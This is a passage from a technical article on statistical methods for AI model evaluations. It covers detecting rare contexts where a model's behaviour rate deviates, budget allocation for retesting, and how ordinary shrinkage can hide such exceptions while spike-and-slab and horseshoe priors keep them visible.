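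Deviating contexts can be detected even when they are hidden among ordinary ones. When *r* is below ¼, the best place to look is at scores about twice the average deviating score. Only a small fraction of deviating contexts score that high, but an even smaller fraction of ordinary contexts do, so there are noticeably more such scores than ordinary contexts alone would produce.

### Detecting exceptions and naming them

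Identifying which contexts deviate takes much stronger deviations than detecting that some do. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, plot the boundaries for both tasks in one diagram. A tester can identify most of the deviating contexts if *r* > β, and all of them, with no false alarms, if *r* > (1 + √(1 − β))². *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) calls these outcomes almost full recovery and exact recovery.

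With 10,000 contexts and β = 0.6, the number of deviating contexts is 10,000^0.4, or about 40, and 2 log *n* is 18.4. The last column of the table converts standard errors into a behaviour rate, assuming 100 conversations per context and a common rate of 2%, which makes one standard error 1.4 percentage points.

| Task | Smallest *r* | Standard errors above the common rate | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
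| Detect that some contexts deviate | 0.10 | 1.4 | 3.9% |
| The same, with Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.2% |
| Name most of them | 0.60 | 3.3 | 6.7% |
| Name all of them | 2.66 | 7.0 | 11.8% |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so for a deviation of a given size, *r* grows in proportion to the number of conversations per context. The table therefore implies that naming most of the deviating contexts takes about six times as much data as detecting that they exist, and naming all of them takes about 27 times as much.

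These results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and they are not always accurate for 10,000 contexts. At exactly 1.4 standard errors, about 33 ordinary contexts, give or take 6, would fall above the best cut-off by chance, and the deviating contexts would add only three or four, too few to detect reliably. At 2.5 standard errors, higher criticism would typically score above 4, so this is a more realistic requirement. Donoho and Jin warn that the necessary *n* can be enormous close to the boundary. In their simulation of a million units, 1,000 of which deviated by about two standard errors, higher criticism separated the two situations well.

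The boundaries for identifying which contexts deviate also differ in reliability. With a deviation of 3.3 standard errors, a cut-off at 3.3 would catch only half of the 40 deviating contexts, along with four or five ordinary ones. With a deviation of 7.0 standard errors, a well-chosen cut-off would classify all 10,000 contexts correctly about four times in five.

The theory needs some adjustment when the scores are counts. In the running example, a rate of 12% is 7.1 standard errors above the common rate, and the formula for identifying all the exceptions requires only 5.1. Yet even the best fixed cut-off sorts all 400 contexts correctly only about half the time. The formula assumes that all scores have the same spread, but the count in a context with a 12% rate has a standard deviation of 3.2, more than twice that in an ordinary context.

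*Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) proves that higher criticism remains optimal for yes-or-no outcomes and other counts if the sample per context grows in proportion to log *n*, although the boundary changes shape. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the theory to deviations of varying strength. If the strengths are random multiples of √(2*r* log *n*), the largest possible multiple determines whether the deviations can be detected, however small the average is.

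*Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018) points out that the boundary for naming every exception comes from the expected number of mistakes. If errors are strongly dependent, this number can be a poor guide to the chance of getting a list with no mistakes, because the mistakes may all fall in a few bad samples.

Test sets also seldom have the same number of conversations for each context. In the running example, a context with only two conversations can't pass the Bonferroni threshold even if both are bad, since its p-value would be 0.0004. Including it still makes the threshold stricter for every other context. Chan shows that both Bonferroni and higher criticism detect more when the tester restricts them to contexts with large enough samples, and that higher criticism needs this restriction to be optimal.

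### Spending a fixed budget

A tester can screen all the contexts briefly and then retest the suspicious ones. If every context gets the same number of conversations, most of the conversations go to contexts that are clearly ordinary.

In the running example, the tester could spend half of the 40,000 conversations on a first round of 50 per context and keep every context with at least 2 cases. About 105 ordinary contexts would pass, and each deviating one would have a nearly 99% chance of passing. The other 20,000 conversations would give each of the remaining 109 or so contexts about 184 new ones. The Bonferroni threshold for 109 tests is 12 cases in 184, which a context with a 12% rate almost always reaches. The tester would find each deviating context 98% of the time and all four 93% of the time, compared with 77% and 36% if the 40,000 conversations were split equally among all the contexts.

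The retest must use only the new conversations, because counting the first-round cases again would treat first-round luck as evidence. Excluding the old data also lets the tester correct for 109 tests instead of 400. But new conversations don't correct a systematic error in the grader, such as misreading a dialect.

Screening helps less with small deviations. A context with a rate of 4% would get through both rounds only about 4% of the time.

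Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar design on searches in which a language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour. Without a statistical correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns these searches reported were false discoveries. The researchers then split the query budget equally between the search and testing its proposals on new queries. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Part of that loss comes from the search having a smaller share of the budget, since the total was the same in both cases.

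A tester can also use the result of each conversation to choose which scenario to run next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared rules for making this choice by replaying 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent in 70 airline scenarios. They weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by its consequences, so a wrong irreversible action counted five times as much as a failed lookup. Their main rule, a form of Thompson sampling, draws a random failure rate for each scenario from its current posterior, multiplies it by the weight and selects the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios where the agent has failed often, or that the tester knows little about, therefore get more trials.

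With 50 trials, this rule found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, and equal allocation found 25%. With 700 trials, the figures were almost 100% and 81%. A simpler rule, which mostly picked the scenario with the highest product of observed failure rate and weight, reached 82% with 50 trials, so Thompson sampling isn't needed for much of the gain. The score counts repeated failures of the same scenario, which makes it a poor measure of how many different problems a tester would discover. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that adaptive rules usually needed fewer model calls to reach the same accuracy as cycling through the prompts in order, but had no significant advantage on the JBB benchmark.

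Adaptive sampling makes standard p-values unreliable, because they are valid only if the tester fixed the sample size beforehand. A tester who keeps sampling an ordinary context until its count looks bad will eventually flag it. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the context is ordinary, like the money left from a $1 bet at fair or unfavourable odds. The tester multiplies the e-values from successive batches, and the product is also an e-value. To limit the false discovery rate to *q* across *n* contexts, the tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *n*/(*q* × *k*), and flags the top *k* contexts. This guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another.

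The flexibility reduces sensitivity somewhat. One permitted conversion turns a p-value *p* into the e-value 1/(2√*p*). In the running example, 10 cases in 100 would give an e-value of about 85, but flagging four of 400 contexts with *q* at 5% requires an e-value of at least 2,000 for each. Other conversions lose less sensitivity, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the data.

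## What does pooling contexts gain, and what does it hide?

A separate test of one context uses data from the other contexts only to set the common rate and the threshold, but those data can also improve the estimate of that context's rate. If one context shows 6 cases in 100 conversations while most show one to three, its true rate is probably below 6%. Statisticians call this use of other units' data pooling, or borrowing strength, and its most common form is shrinkage.

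### The shrinkage formula

Ordinary shrinkage moves every direct estimate the same proportion of the way towards a common value, usually the average over all contexts:

estimate = common value + *w* × (direct estimate − common value)

The weight *w* ranges from 0, which gives every context the common value, to 1, which keeps the direct estimates.

The best weight balances two kinds of error. Let *d* be the difference between a context's true rate and the common value, and *e* the chance error in its direct estimate. The shrunk estimate then misses the true rate by *we* − (1 − *w*)*d*. The average of the square of this error is

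*w*²σ² + (1 − *w*)²*A*

where σ² is the sampling variance (the average of *e*²) and *A* is the variance of the true rates between contexts (the average of *d*²). The cross term disappears because chance errors average zero whatever the true rate is. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

*w* = *A*/(*A* + σ²)

The tester should therefore shrink the estimates more when contexts differ little or data are scarce. At the best weight, the average squared error is *w*σ², compared with σ² for the direct estimates, so a weight of one third reduces it by two thirds.

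A Bayesian argument leads to the same formula. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true values are normally distributed around the common value with variance *A*, and that the chance errors are also normal. The posterior mean is then exactly the shrunk estimate, and the posterior variance is *w*σ².

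### James-Stein and empirical Bayes

The tester doesn't know *A*. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a version of shrinkage that takes the weight from the data. For *K* contexts with equal samples, shrunk towards their own average, the weight is

*w* = 1 − (*K* − 3)σ²/*S*

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the direct estimates and their average. If the result is negative, the tester uses zero. When the chance errors are normal with the same known variance and there are at least four contexts, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the direct estimates, whatever the true values are. The contexts don't have to resemble one another, although the gain is small if they differ a lot. But the guarantee is only about the total, and the error for any one context can increase.

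Empirical Bayes methods give nearly the same answer by treating the true rates as draws from a distribution and estimating that distribution from the data. The direct estimates vary partly because the contexts differ and partly by chance, so subtracting the sampling variance from their total variance gives an estimate of *A*. The tester again sets this estimate to zero if it is negative.

### Tests on AI models

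In an early test on language models, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues at Amazon estimated the accuracy of four small open models on individual topics within larger question sets (*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, 2024). They drew small samples, some with only 10 questions on a topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full set, repeating this 1,000 times.

They shrank each direct estimate towards a regression model's prediction rather than a single average. The regression predicted accuracy from the text of the questions and the evaluated model's confidence and identity. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with direct estimates and 20% compared with the regression predictions alone. Confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most covered the true value at least 90% of the time, against a target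 of 95%.

The gain from pooling depends on how much data each topic has. In a separate experiment with equal samples, shrinkage typically cut the squared error by 19% with 10 questions per topic and by 14% with 50. On one set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large, shrinkage had 60% more squared error than direct estimates. The regression's predictions differed between models but hardly at all between tasks for the same model, so in practice Fogliato and colleagues were mostly shrinking each topic's estimate towards the model's own average.

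Herlihy and colleagues looked at groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Hispanic women over 80. Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from attributes like age and race, plus a separate term for each group. A penalty on the size of all the terms keeps most of the group terms at zero unless the data support them. They tested the method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each sample contained 5,000 admissions divided into 32 groups, almost half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

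Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than direct estimates, especially for the small groups. The simple formula therefore gave most of the benefit for point estimates. Structured regression also produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones without missing the true value more often.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, modelled the full distribution of a prediction model's scores in every group. In the later comparison on the diabetes data, this older method did worse because its intervals, though the narrowest, missed the true value much too often. Miller and colleagues had recommended checking the fit on held-out data and going back to direct estimates if no pooled model passed.

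### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built pooling into a software package for evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) model each success or failure as a binomial outcome. They assume that the log-odds of success, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a success rate *p*, are normally distributed across domains. The mean and spread of this distribution have their own priors, so the data determine how strongly the domains are pooled. Further levels can represent subdomains within domains, or several language models. The researchers recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

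Their first worked example has far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% on reasoning (83–85%). The paper presents these intervals as more honest than the narrower standard errors. But a 95% interval is about four times as wide as a standard error, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals would be almost identical to these. With this much data, pooling barely changes the estimate for each domain. The overall score does change, because HiBayES places it midway between the two domains, whereas a plain average over all questions would be about 78%.

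Another example, closer to the problem of rare exceptions, is on the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page. It describes an agent benchmark on which AI models always solved some tasks and never solved others. A statistical model that allowed extra variation in success rates fitted these results better than a plain binomial one. Such comparisons can reveal that the assumed pattern of variation is wrong.

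Two of Luettgau and colleagues' recommendations are risky when searching for deviating contexts. First, they say that estimating everything in one model removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons. Shrinkage does reduce the exaggerated estimates that a search over many contexts produces, but it limits false alarms only as far as the assumed distribution is right, and it doesn't guarantee any particular false discovery rate. Second, they treat two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A context with ten conversations has a wide interval, which could easily contain the interval for the common rate, so by this rule the tester would declare the context normal because it had so little data.

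### What happens to the four deviating contexts

In the example with 400 contexts, the true rates have a variance *A* of 0.000099. The sampling variance, calculated from the overall rate of 2.1%, is 0.021 × 0.979/100, or 0.000206. The weight is therefore just under one third, and a context with 12 cases in 100 conversations gets the estimate

2.1% + 0.325 × (12% − 2.1%) = 5.3%

A reader of the results would see a context somewhat worse than average, when its true rate is six times the common one. The reported figure would also vary between samples, because the tester has to estimate *A*. It would fall between about 4.4% and 6% in two samples out of three. HiBayES works with log-odds, but that wouldn't solve the problem. If its normal distribution had the same mean and variance as the example, it would report about 6%.

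However, this does very well by the usual measure. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

| Contexts | Direct estimates | Shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 396 ordinary | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 deviating | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| All 400 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Shrinkage cuts the average squared error by about two thirds but more than quadruples the squared error for the deviating contexts, which are too few to affect the average much.

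The estimate for a deviating context also depends on how many other contexts deviate. If only one of the 400 contexts had a rate of 12%, *A* would be smaller, and an observed rate of 12% would shrink to 3.1%. If 40 contexts had that rate, the estimate would be 9.8%. The context's own data are the same in both cases, so ordinary shrinkage hides deviating contexts most when they are rarest. Collecting more data reduces this effect. With 1,000 conversations in every context and four deviating contexts, the estimate would be 10.3%.

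Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the contexts if all have equally many conversations, but it can if the sample sizes differ. With equal samples, the four exceptions would still be at or near the top of a ranked list. Shrinkage does harm when someone compares the estimates with a fixed limit. Suppose a developer investigates every context with an estimated rate of at least 10%. A deviating context, with a true rate of 12%, reaches this limit 77% of the time on its direct estimate. Its shrunk estimate reaches the limit only if there are at least 27 cases in 100 conversations, which almost never happens at that true rate.

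Confidence intervals can also hide the problem. The simplest interval extends about two posterior standard deviations, here 1.6 percentage points, either side of the shrunk estimate. In the example, such intervals would contain the true rate for nearly 99% of contexts, well above the nominal 95%, but almost never for any of the four deviating ones. Fogliato and colleagues used a more robust construction that widens the intervals when a few units are extreme, but it too guarantees coverage only on average over all units. They warn against using the intervals carelessly to test hypotheses about individual groups, and say that someone interested in only a few of the groups shouldn't be minimising the average error.

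Herlihy and colleagues found the same movement towards the mean in real data when they reanalysed the word error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems. The direct estimates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and structured regression brought both closer to the average. The shift was larger when the researchers counted each of the 105 speakers once instead of treating 4,282 audio clips as independent. They had no larger data set to show whether the adjusted estimates were more accurate, so the regression may have removed noise, hidden part of a real disparity, or both.

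### The Clemente problem

The standard example of this drawback comes from baseball. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used shrinkage to predict the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente led with .400, and the average was .265. Shrinkage predicted .290 for Clemente, keeping less than a fifth of his lead over the average (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011, *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*). He finished with .346. Efron later named this the Clemente problem and asked, "How to protect atypical cases from too much indirect evidence?"

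This happens partly because the method minimises squared error averaged over all units, so small improvements for most players can outweigh a large error for one exceptional player. It also happens because the normal prior makes extreme true values very unlikely, so most of any large deviation is treated as chance. Together, the two shrink every deviation by the same proportion, however large it is.

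Pericchi and Pérez point out that assuming a larger *A* doesn't fix this, because it weakens the shrinkage of every estimate. In the example with 400 contexts, a weight of 0.9 would raise the estimate for an observed 12% to 11%. But an ordinary context that happened to show 8 cases would then get an estimate of 7.4%, and the average squared error would be 2.5 times its minimum. Shrinkage should instead be weaker only for large deviations. Pericchi and Pérez do this with heavier-tailed priors, one of which raises Clemente's prediction to .314.

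### The tyranny of the majority

Economists face the same problem when they estimate the quality of individual teachers, hospitals or employers. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, call it a "tyranny of the majority" and trace it to the choice of loss function. Aggregate loss is the squared error averaged over all units, while individual loss is the squared error for one unit and is the relevant measure when a decision concerns that unit alone.

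A statistical model can give each unit *i* its own variance λ*i*², which describes how far that unit could plausibly lie from the common mean. The best weight on the unit's own observation is then λ*i*²/(λ*i*² + its sampling variance). The James-Stein estimator instead uses the same weight for every unit. The resulting bias is the difference between this shared weight and the unit's best weight, multiplied by the unit's observed deviation from the mean, so it is largest for outliers.

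A unit's own variance is hard to learn from one short history. Giacomini and colleagues therefore choose a weight that limits the worst-case loss compared with the ideal weight:

*w* = 1 − 1/√(*R* + 1)

Here *R* is the largest squared deviation of any single observation from the common mean, divided by the estimated sampling variance of the unit's average. The rule estimates that variance from the differences between successive observations of the same unit.

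To apply this to a behaviour rate, a tester could divide the 100 conversations in each context into five batches of 20. Suppose a deviating context shows 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2 cases in its batches, 12 in all. The weight is 0.82 and the estimate is 10.2%, much closer to the true rate than the 5.3% from ordinary shrinkage. But suppose an ordinary context with a true rate of 2% happens to show 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 cases, 6 in all. Its weight is 0.80 and its estimate is 5.2%, whereas ordinary shrinkage would give 3.4%. The rule preserves exceptions mainly by shrinking every estimate less, and it doesn't account for an observed 6% being much more likely than an observed 12% to be due to chance.

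The paper's results show the same trade-off. In simulations with normally distributed true values, James-Stein had the lower average error. Individual weights did better when the distribution had heavier tails, so that extreme true values were more common. The researchers also used data from an experiment that sent fictitious job applications to large American employers, and predicted the gap between the contact rates of men and women at 72 firms. Individual weights had the lowest average squared error, at 0.00294, compared with 0.00297 for each firm's plain average and 0.00312 for James-Stein. The choice of method made a larger difference to how many firms had a large predicted gap. With individual weights, 4.29% of firms had a predicted gap above five percentage points, compared with 1.43% under an empirical Bayes method.

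### Extremes are often noise

Defenders of ordinary shrinkage can reply that most extreme results are exaggerated, and the baseball data support them. Frank Robinson hit .378 in his first 45 at-bats, the second-highest average, and .298 for the rest of the season. Shrinkage had predicted .286. Frank Howard fell from .356 to .276, against a prediction of .282, and Jay Johnstone fell from .333 to .222. Thurman Munson rose from .178, the second-lowest average, to .316, better than everyone except Clemente. Over all 18 players, the raw averages had 3.5 times the squared error of the shrunk ones.

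Even for Clemente, the well-known counterexample, pooling did only slightly worse than ignoring the other players would have. The shrunk prediction was too low by .056, and his raw average was too high by .054.

The reply also holds for moderately high counts in the example with 400 contexts, where most contexts with 6 or more cases are ordinary, but it is much weaker for a count of 12. If the tester knew that 1% of contexts had a rate of 12% and the rest had a rate of 2%, the best estimate would be 2.2% for a context with 6 cases and 12.0% for one with 12. Ordinary shrinkage gives 3.4% and 5.3%, so its estimate is too high for the context with 6 cases, which is probably ordinary, and far too low for the one with 12, which is clearly an exception.

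This happens because the formula uses only the mean and variance of the true rates, so it would give almost the same weight for the earlier model with rates spread evenly between 0.4% and 3.8%. For that model, an observed 8% would become 4%, which is sensible when no true rate exceeds 3.8%. Ordinary shrinkage works well for such diffuse heterogeneity, but the tester can't determine from the weight alone which kind of heterogeneity is present.

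### Choosing by the purpose of the estimate

Ordinary shrinkage works well when the tester needs a full table of rates, counts errors in all contexts equally and has reason to think the differences are spread across many contexts. It also works when the common value comes from a regression that predicts which contexts will be worse, since each estimate then moves towards a value suited to its context. In the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, information about the topic added little, so a tester can't count on having such predictors.

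A search for exceptions should test the raw counts, with a correction for multiple testing. Shrinking the estimates before applying a threshold removes most of the signal. Once a context is flagged, sampling new conversations from it is a better way to measure its rate than shrinkage. With 1,000 new conversations, the direct estimate for a context with a true rate of 12% would usually be within two percentage points of that rate.

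When collecting more data is impractical, the tester has to decide how much worse it is to underestimate a real exception than to overestimate how unusual an ordinary context is. Pericchi and Pérez show that this decision is closely related to the choice of prior, because giving more weight to errors in units far from the centre can produce exactly the same estimates as using ordinary squared error with a prior that makes extreme values more likely.

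## How can a statistical model keep the few exceptions visible?

Ordinary shrinkage removes the same proportion of every deviation, about two thirds in the example with 400 contexts. To keep exceptions visible, a method has to remove most of a small deviation but little of a large one. Several methods do this by assuming that real deviations are few.

### The spike-and-slab prior

The most direct method is to build into the prior the assumption that only a few contexts deviate from the common rate. Under a spike-and-slab prior, each context has exactly the common rate with probability 1 − *q* (the spike). With probability *q* it deviates, and its rate comes from a wide distribution (the slab). The value of *q* reflects how many contexts the tester expects to deviate, and the slab's width reflects how far.

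For a context with *k* cases in 100 conversations, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds of deviating = *q*/(1 − *q*) × P(*k* if deviating)/P(*k* if ordinary)

Take again the tester who knows that 1% of contexts have a rate of exactly 12% and the rest 2%, so that *q* is 1%. The slab is then also a single point, and the last factor is

(0.12/0.02)^*k* × (0.88/0.98)^(100 − *k*)

With 12 cases, this factor is about 168,000. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 1,700 to 1, and the probability that the context deviates is above 99.9%. Each case removed divides the odds by 6.7, so the probability is about 46% with 8 cases and 2% with 6.

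The usual estimate of the context's rate is the posterior mean, which here is the average of 12% and 2% weighted by these probabilities.

| Cases in 100 | Probability of deviating | Spike-and-slab estimate | Ordinary shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 46% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 85% | 10.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 11.7% | 4.7% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 12.0% | 5.3% |

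The spike-and-slab estimate stays nearly flat up to 6 cases, then rises to almost 12% by the tenth. Its typical error is 0.2 percentage points for ordinary contexts and 3.0 for deviating ones, compared with 0.5 and 6.8 for ordinary shrinkage. These are best-case results, because the tester knows both rates and *q*.

The estimate of 6.6% for 8 cases averages two possibilities that are about equally likely, and no context in this set-up actually has that rate. Moon and colleagues note that the posterior median, unlike the mean, can exactly equal the common value when the deviation is small. Here the median would be 2% for 8 cases and 12% for 9. For a context this close to the boundary, the probability of deviating is more informative than either estimate, and it is sensible to run more conversations.

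### How wide should the slab be?

In practice, a tester doesn't know that deviating contexts have a rate of 12%. They might instead assume that the rates of deviating contexts follow a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A context with 12 cases then still has a 99.8% probability of being a deviating one, and its estimated rate is 11.8%. With 8 cases, the probability falls to 37%.

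Letting the slab run evenly from 0 to 100%, to avoid assuming anything about deviating rates, makes moderate deviations harder to recognise. With this slab, a context with 12 cases has a 99.3% probability of deviating, but one with 8 cases has only a 12% probability. The slab puts most of its probability on rates like 40% or 90%, under which 8 cases would be very surprising, so it has little left for the rates that would explain them.

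Moon and colleagues use a normal distribution as the slab, which gives a convenient formula. Let *y* be the number of standard errors by which the direct estimate exceeds the common rate, and *v* the variance of the slab in squared standard errors. The posterior odds of deviating are

*q*/(1 − *q*) × 1/√(1 + *v*) × exp(½ × *v*/(1 + *v*) × *y*²)

The middle factor is a penalty for a wide slab. The last factor grows exponentially with the squared deviation, so a large enough deviation outweighs any reasonable choice of *q* and *v*. The posterior mean of the deviation is the probability of deviating times *v*/(1 + *v*) × *y*. If the slab has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *v* is about 51, and the estimate for a context that clearly deviates is only 2% smaller than its observed deviation.

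This formula assumes normally distributed errors, but small counts are far from normal. Eight cases are 4.3 standard errors above the common rate, so the formula gives the context a 92% probability of deviating. That is much too high, because an ordinary context reaches 8 cases about 100 times as often as the normal distribution predicts. For rare behaviours, it is better to calculate the odds from binomial probabilities, as above.

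### The local false discovery rate

Bradley Efron reached a closely related method from the study of multiple testing, where geneticists compare thousands of genes at once. In his two-groups model, a share *p*₀ of the units are ordinary and their test scores have density *f*₀. The others have density *f*₁. The local false discovery rate at a score *z* is

*p*₀*f*₀(*z*)/(*p*₀*f*₀(*z*) + *p*₁*f*₁(*z*))

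where *p*₁ is 1 − *p*₀. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, a reply to Efron by his co-author on the baseball study, points out that this is simply the posterior probability that a unit with score *z* is ordinary. In the running example with known rates it is 54% for a context with 8 cases.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average of these local rates over everything the tester flags. If the tester flags every context with 8 or more cases, about 9% of the flagged contexts will be ordinary, but more than half of those with exactly 8 cases will be ordinary. A list can therefore meet a 10% limit even though its weakest entries are more likely than not to be ordinary.

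The two-groups model also removes the need to choose a slab, because the denominator is the overall density of the scores, which the tester can estimate from the data. The tester still needs *p*₀ and *f*₀, but theory often supplies *f*₀. This works well with thousands of units. With 400 contexts, of which four deviate, the important part of the distribution contains only a handful of scores, so any estimate of its density will be rough. Morris adds that the method is valid only if the same *p*₀, *f*₀ and *f*₁ apply to every unit.

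### Sensitivity to the assumed sparsity

The choice of *q* matters most for the contexts that are hardest to judge. The table gives the probability that a context deviates, again assuming known rates of 2% and 12%.

| Cases in 100 | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 8 | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 99.94% | 99.995% |

A hundredfold change in *q* reclassifies a context with 8 cases from a probable false alarm to a probable exception, but makes no practical difference for a context with 12.

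Moon and colleagues estimate *q* from the data. They put priors on *q* and the slab width and update both using all the units together, so many large deviations raise the estimate of *q* and few lower it. In a simulation, they compared this method with assuming that all units are identical and with assuming that all differ. When the true *q* was near 0 or 1, the spike-and-slab estimates were about as accurate as those from whichever assumption was nearly correct. When it was between 0.2 and 0.8, they were clearly more accurate than those from either assumption.

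However, 400 contexts can't determine a small *q* precisely. Even if the tester knew that exactly four deviated, and started with all values of *q* equally likely, *q* could plausibly lie between 0.4% and 2.5%. The probability for a context with 8 cases would range from 25% to 68%. A full Bayesian analysis averages over this range, which is better than picking one value, but the result still depends partly on the prior for *q*.

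A high estimate of *q* also doesn't guarantee that using a separate value for each unit will improve predictions. Moon and colleagues found diffuse heterogeneity in the broad sample of American workers, but a model that gave everyone the same return to experience forecast the next year's earnings slightly better on average.

### The horseshoe prior

The spike-and-slab prior sorts contexts into two groups. The horseshoe prior instead uses one continuous distribution with a sharp peak at the common value and very heavy tails. The horseshoe prior draws the deviation of context *i* from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τλᵢ. All contexts share the global scale τ, which sets the general strength of the shrinkage. Each context has its own local scale λᵢ, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve whose tail is so heavy that it has no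 finite mean.

Given the two scales, the share of the observed deviation that shrinkage removes is

κ*i* = *D**i*/(*D**i* + τ²λ*i*²)

where *D**i* is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. If τ and *D**i* both equal 1, the prior distribution of κ*i* is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 (no shrinkage) and 1 (complete shrinkage). The prior gets its name from this shape.

Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, explain why the horseshoe shrinks large deviations very little. Under a normal prior, the amount subtracted grows in proportion to the observed deviation *r*. Under the horseshoe, it is approximately 2*D*/*r* once *r* is large, so it falls as the deviation grows. This happens because a large deviation is good evidence that λ*i* is large, and a large λ*i* means little shrinkage. In the running example, 12 cases correspond to a deviation of 10 percentage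 points. If *D* is the sampling variance that ordinary shrinkage used, the horseshoe would subtract about 0.4 of a point, giving an estimate of 11.6%.

This happens only when the deviation is large enough. Zhai and Ročková (2026), in *Horseshoe Predictive Inference*, show that the posterior distribution of λ*i* always has a peak at zero and gains a second at a larger value as the deviation grows. The second peak becomes dominant when the deviation is on the order of √log(1/τ) standard errors. A smaller τ raises this threshold, so τ has much the same role as *q*. In Bhadra and Polson's theory, the ideal τ is roughly the share of exceptional units times √log(1/share), which is about 0.02 for 4 contexts in 400.

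Since the tester doesn't know that share, Bhadra and Polson recommend giving τ its own half-Cauchy prior. The tester can instead choose the value of τ that makes the data most probable, but this estimate needs a lower limit of one over the number of units. Without the limit, τ can collapse to zero when no unit stands out, which shrinks every deviation to zero. Zhai and Ročková found in simulations that when some deviations were strong and others weak, the learned τ followed the number of strong ones, so strong deviations do little to keep weak ones visible.

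The result also depends on how the tester measures *D*. If the tester instead uses the larger standard error of a context with a 12% rate, 3.2 percentage points, 12 cases are only 3.1 standard errors above the common rate. With τ at 0.02, the horseshoe would then reduce the estimate to about 3.5%, which is lower than the estimate from ordinary shrinkage. Bhadra and Polson avoid this in their analysis of counts by taking the logarithm of the observed count (plus a half) divided by the expected count, which has a variance of about one over the observed count. On that scale, 12 cases are 6.5 standard errors above the common rate, so the context escapes shrinkage.

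### How the horseshoe performs

Bhadra and Polson compared the horseshoe with ordinary shrinkage, which uses a normal prior, and with spatial smoothing, which moves each area's estimate towards those of its neighbours. They used simulated maps of 49 areas, with 100 simulations for each of three patterns. The table gives the mean squared error of each method as a share of the direct estimator's.

| True pattern | Ordinary shrinkage | Spatial smoothing | Horseshoe |
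|---|---|---|---|
| Six areas deviate strongly, the rest not at all | 66% | 69% | 42% |
| Areas vary smoothly across the map | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Every area deviates, following a normal distribution | 38% | 40% | 43% |

In the sparse case, the horseshoe also had the shortest 95% intervals, and they contained the true value 97% of the time. In the other two cases, it was less accurate than both rivals, and its intervals contained the true value only 87 or 88% of the time. Overconfidence was thus the larger problem with wrongly assuming sparsity, since the increase in estimation error was fairly small.

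The sparse case was favourable, with effects several times the typical noise. When Bhadra and Polson varied the size of the six deviations, all three methods did equally well at the smallest size, which was within the noise of the less precisely measured areas. At six times that size, spatial smoothing had 2.5 times the horseshoe's error. The horseshoe's error was highest at sizes in between, where a deviation is large enough to matter but too small to escape shrinkage reliably. In a search for deviating contexts, the contexts with 7 or 8 cases fall in this middle range.

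On real data for lip cancer in 56 Scottish districts, the horseshoe predicted rates poorly but helped find exceptions. The disease varies smoothly across the country. When Bhadra and Polson predicted districts they had left out, spatial smoothing had a squared error of 0.42, ordinary shrinkage 0.67 and the horseshoe 0.83, marginally worse than predicting the overall average everywhere. But the values of κ*i* gave a useful ranking. Of the five districts with the least shrinkage, the disease was 3.2 to 4.5 times as common as expected in three and unusually rare in two. In 200 further simulations with sparse deviations, this ranking placed a randomly chosen exceptional area above a randomly chosen ordinary one 95% of the time.

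### A trimmed mean, then LASSO

Spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors, as described so far, compare contexts on a single number. A tester may also want to know how a behaviour depends on features of the prompt, such as its language, length or whether it contains code, and whether that dependence varies across products built on the same model. Each product then has several coefficients, one for each feature.

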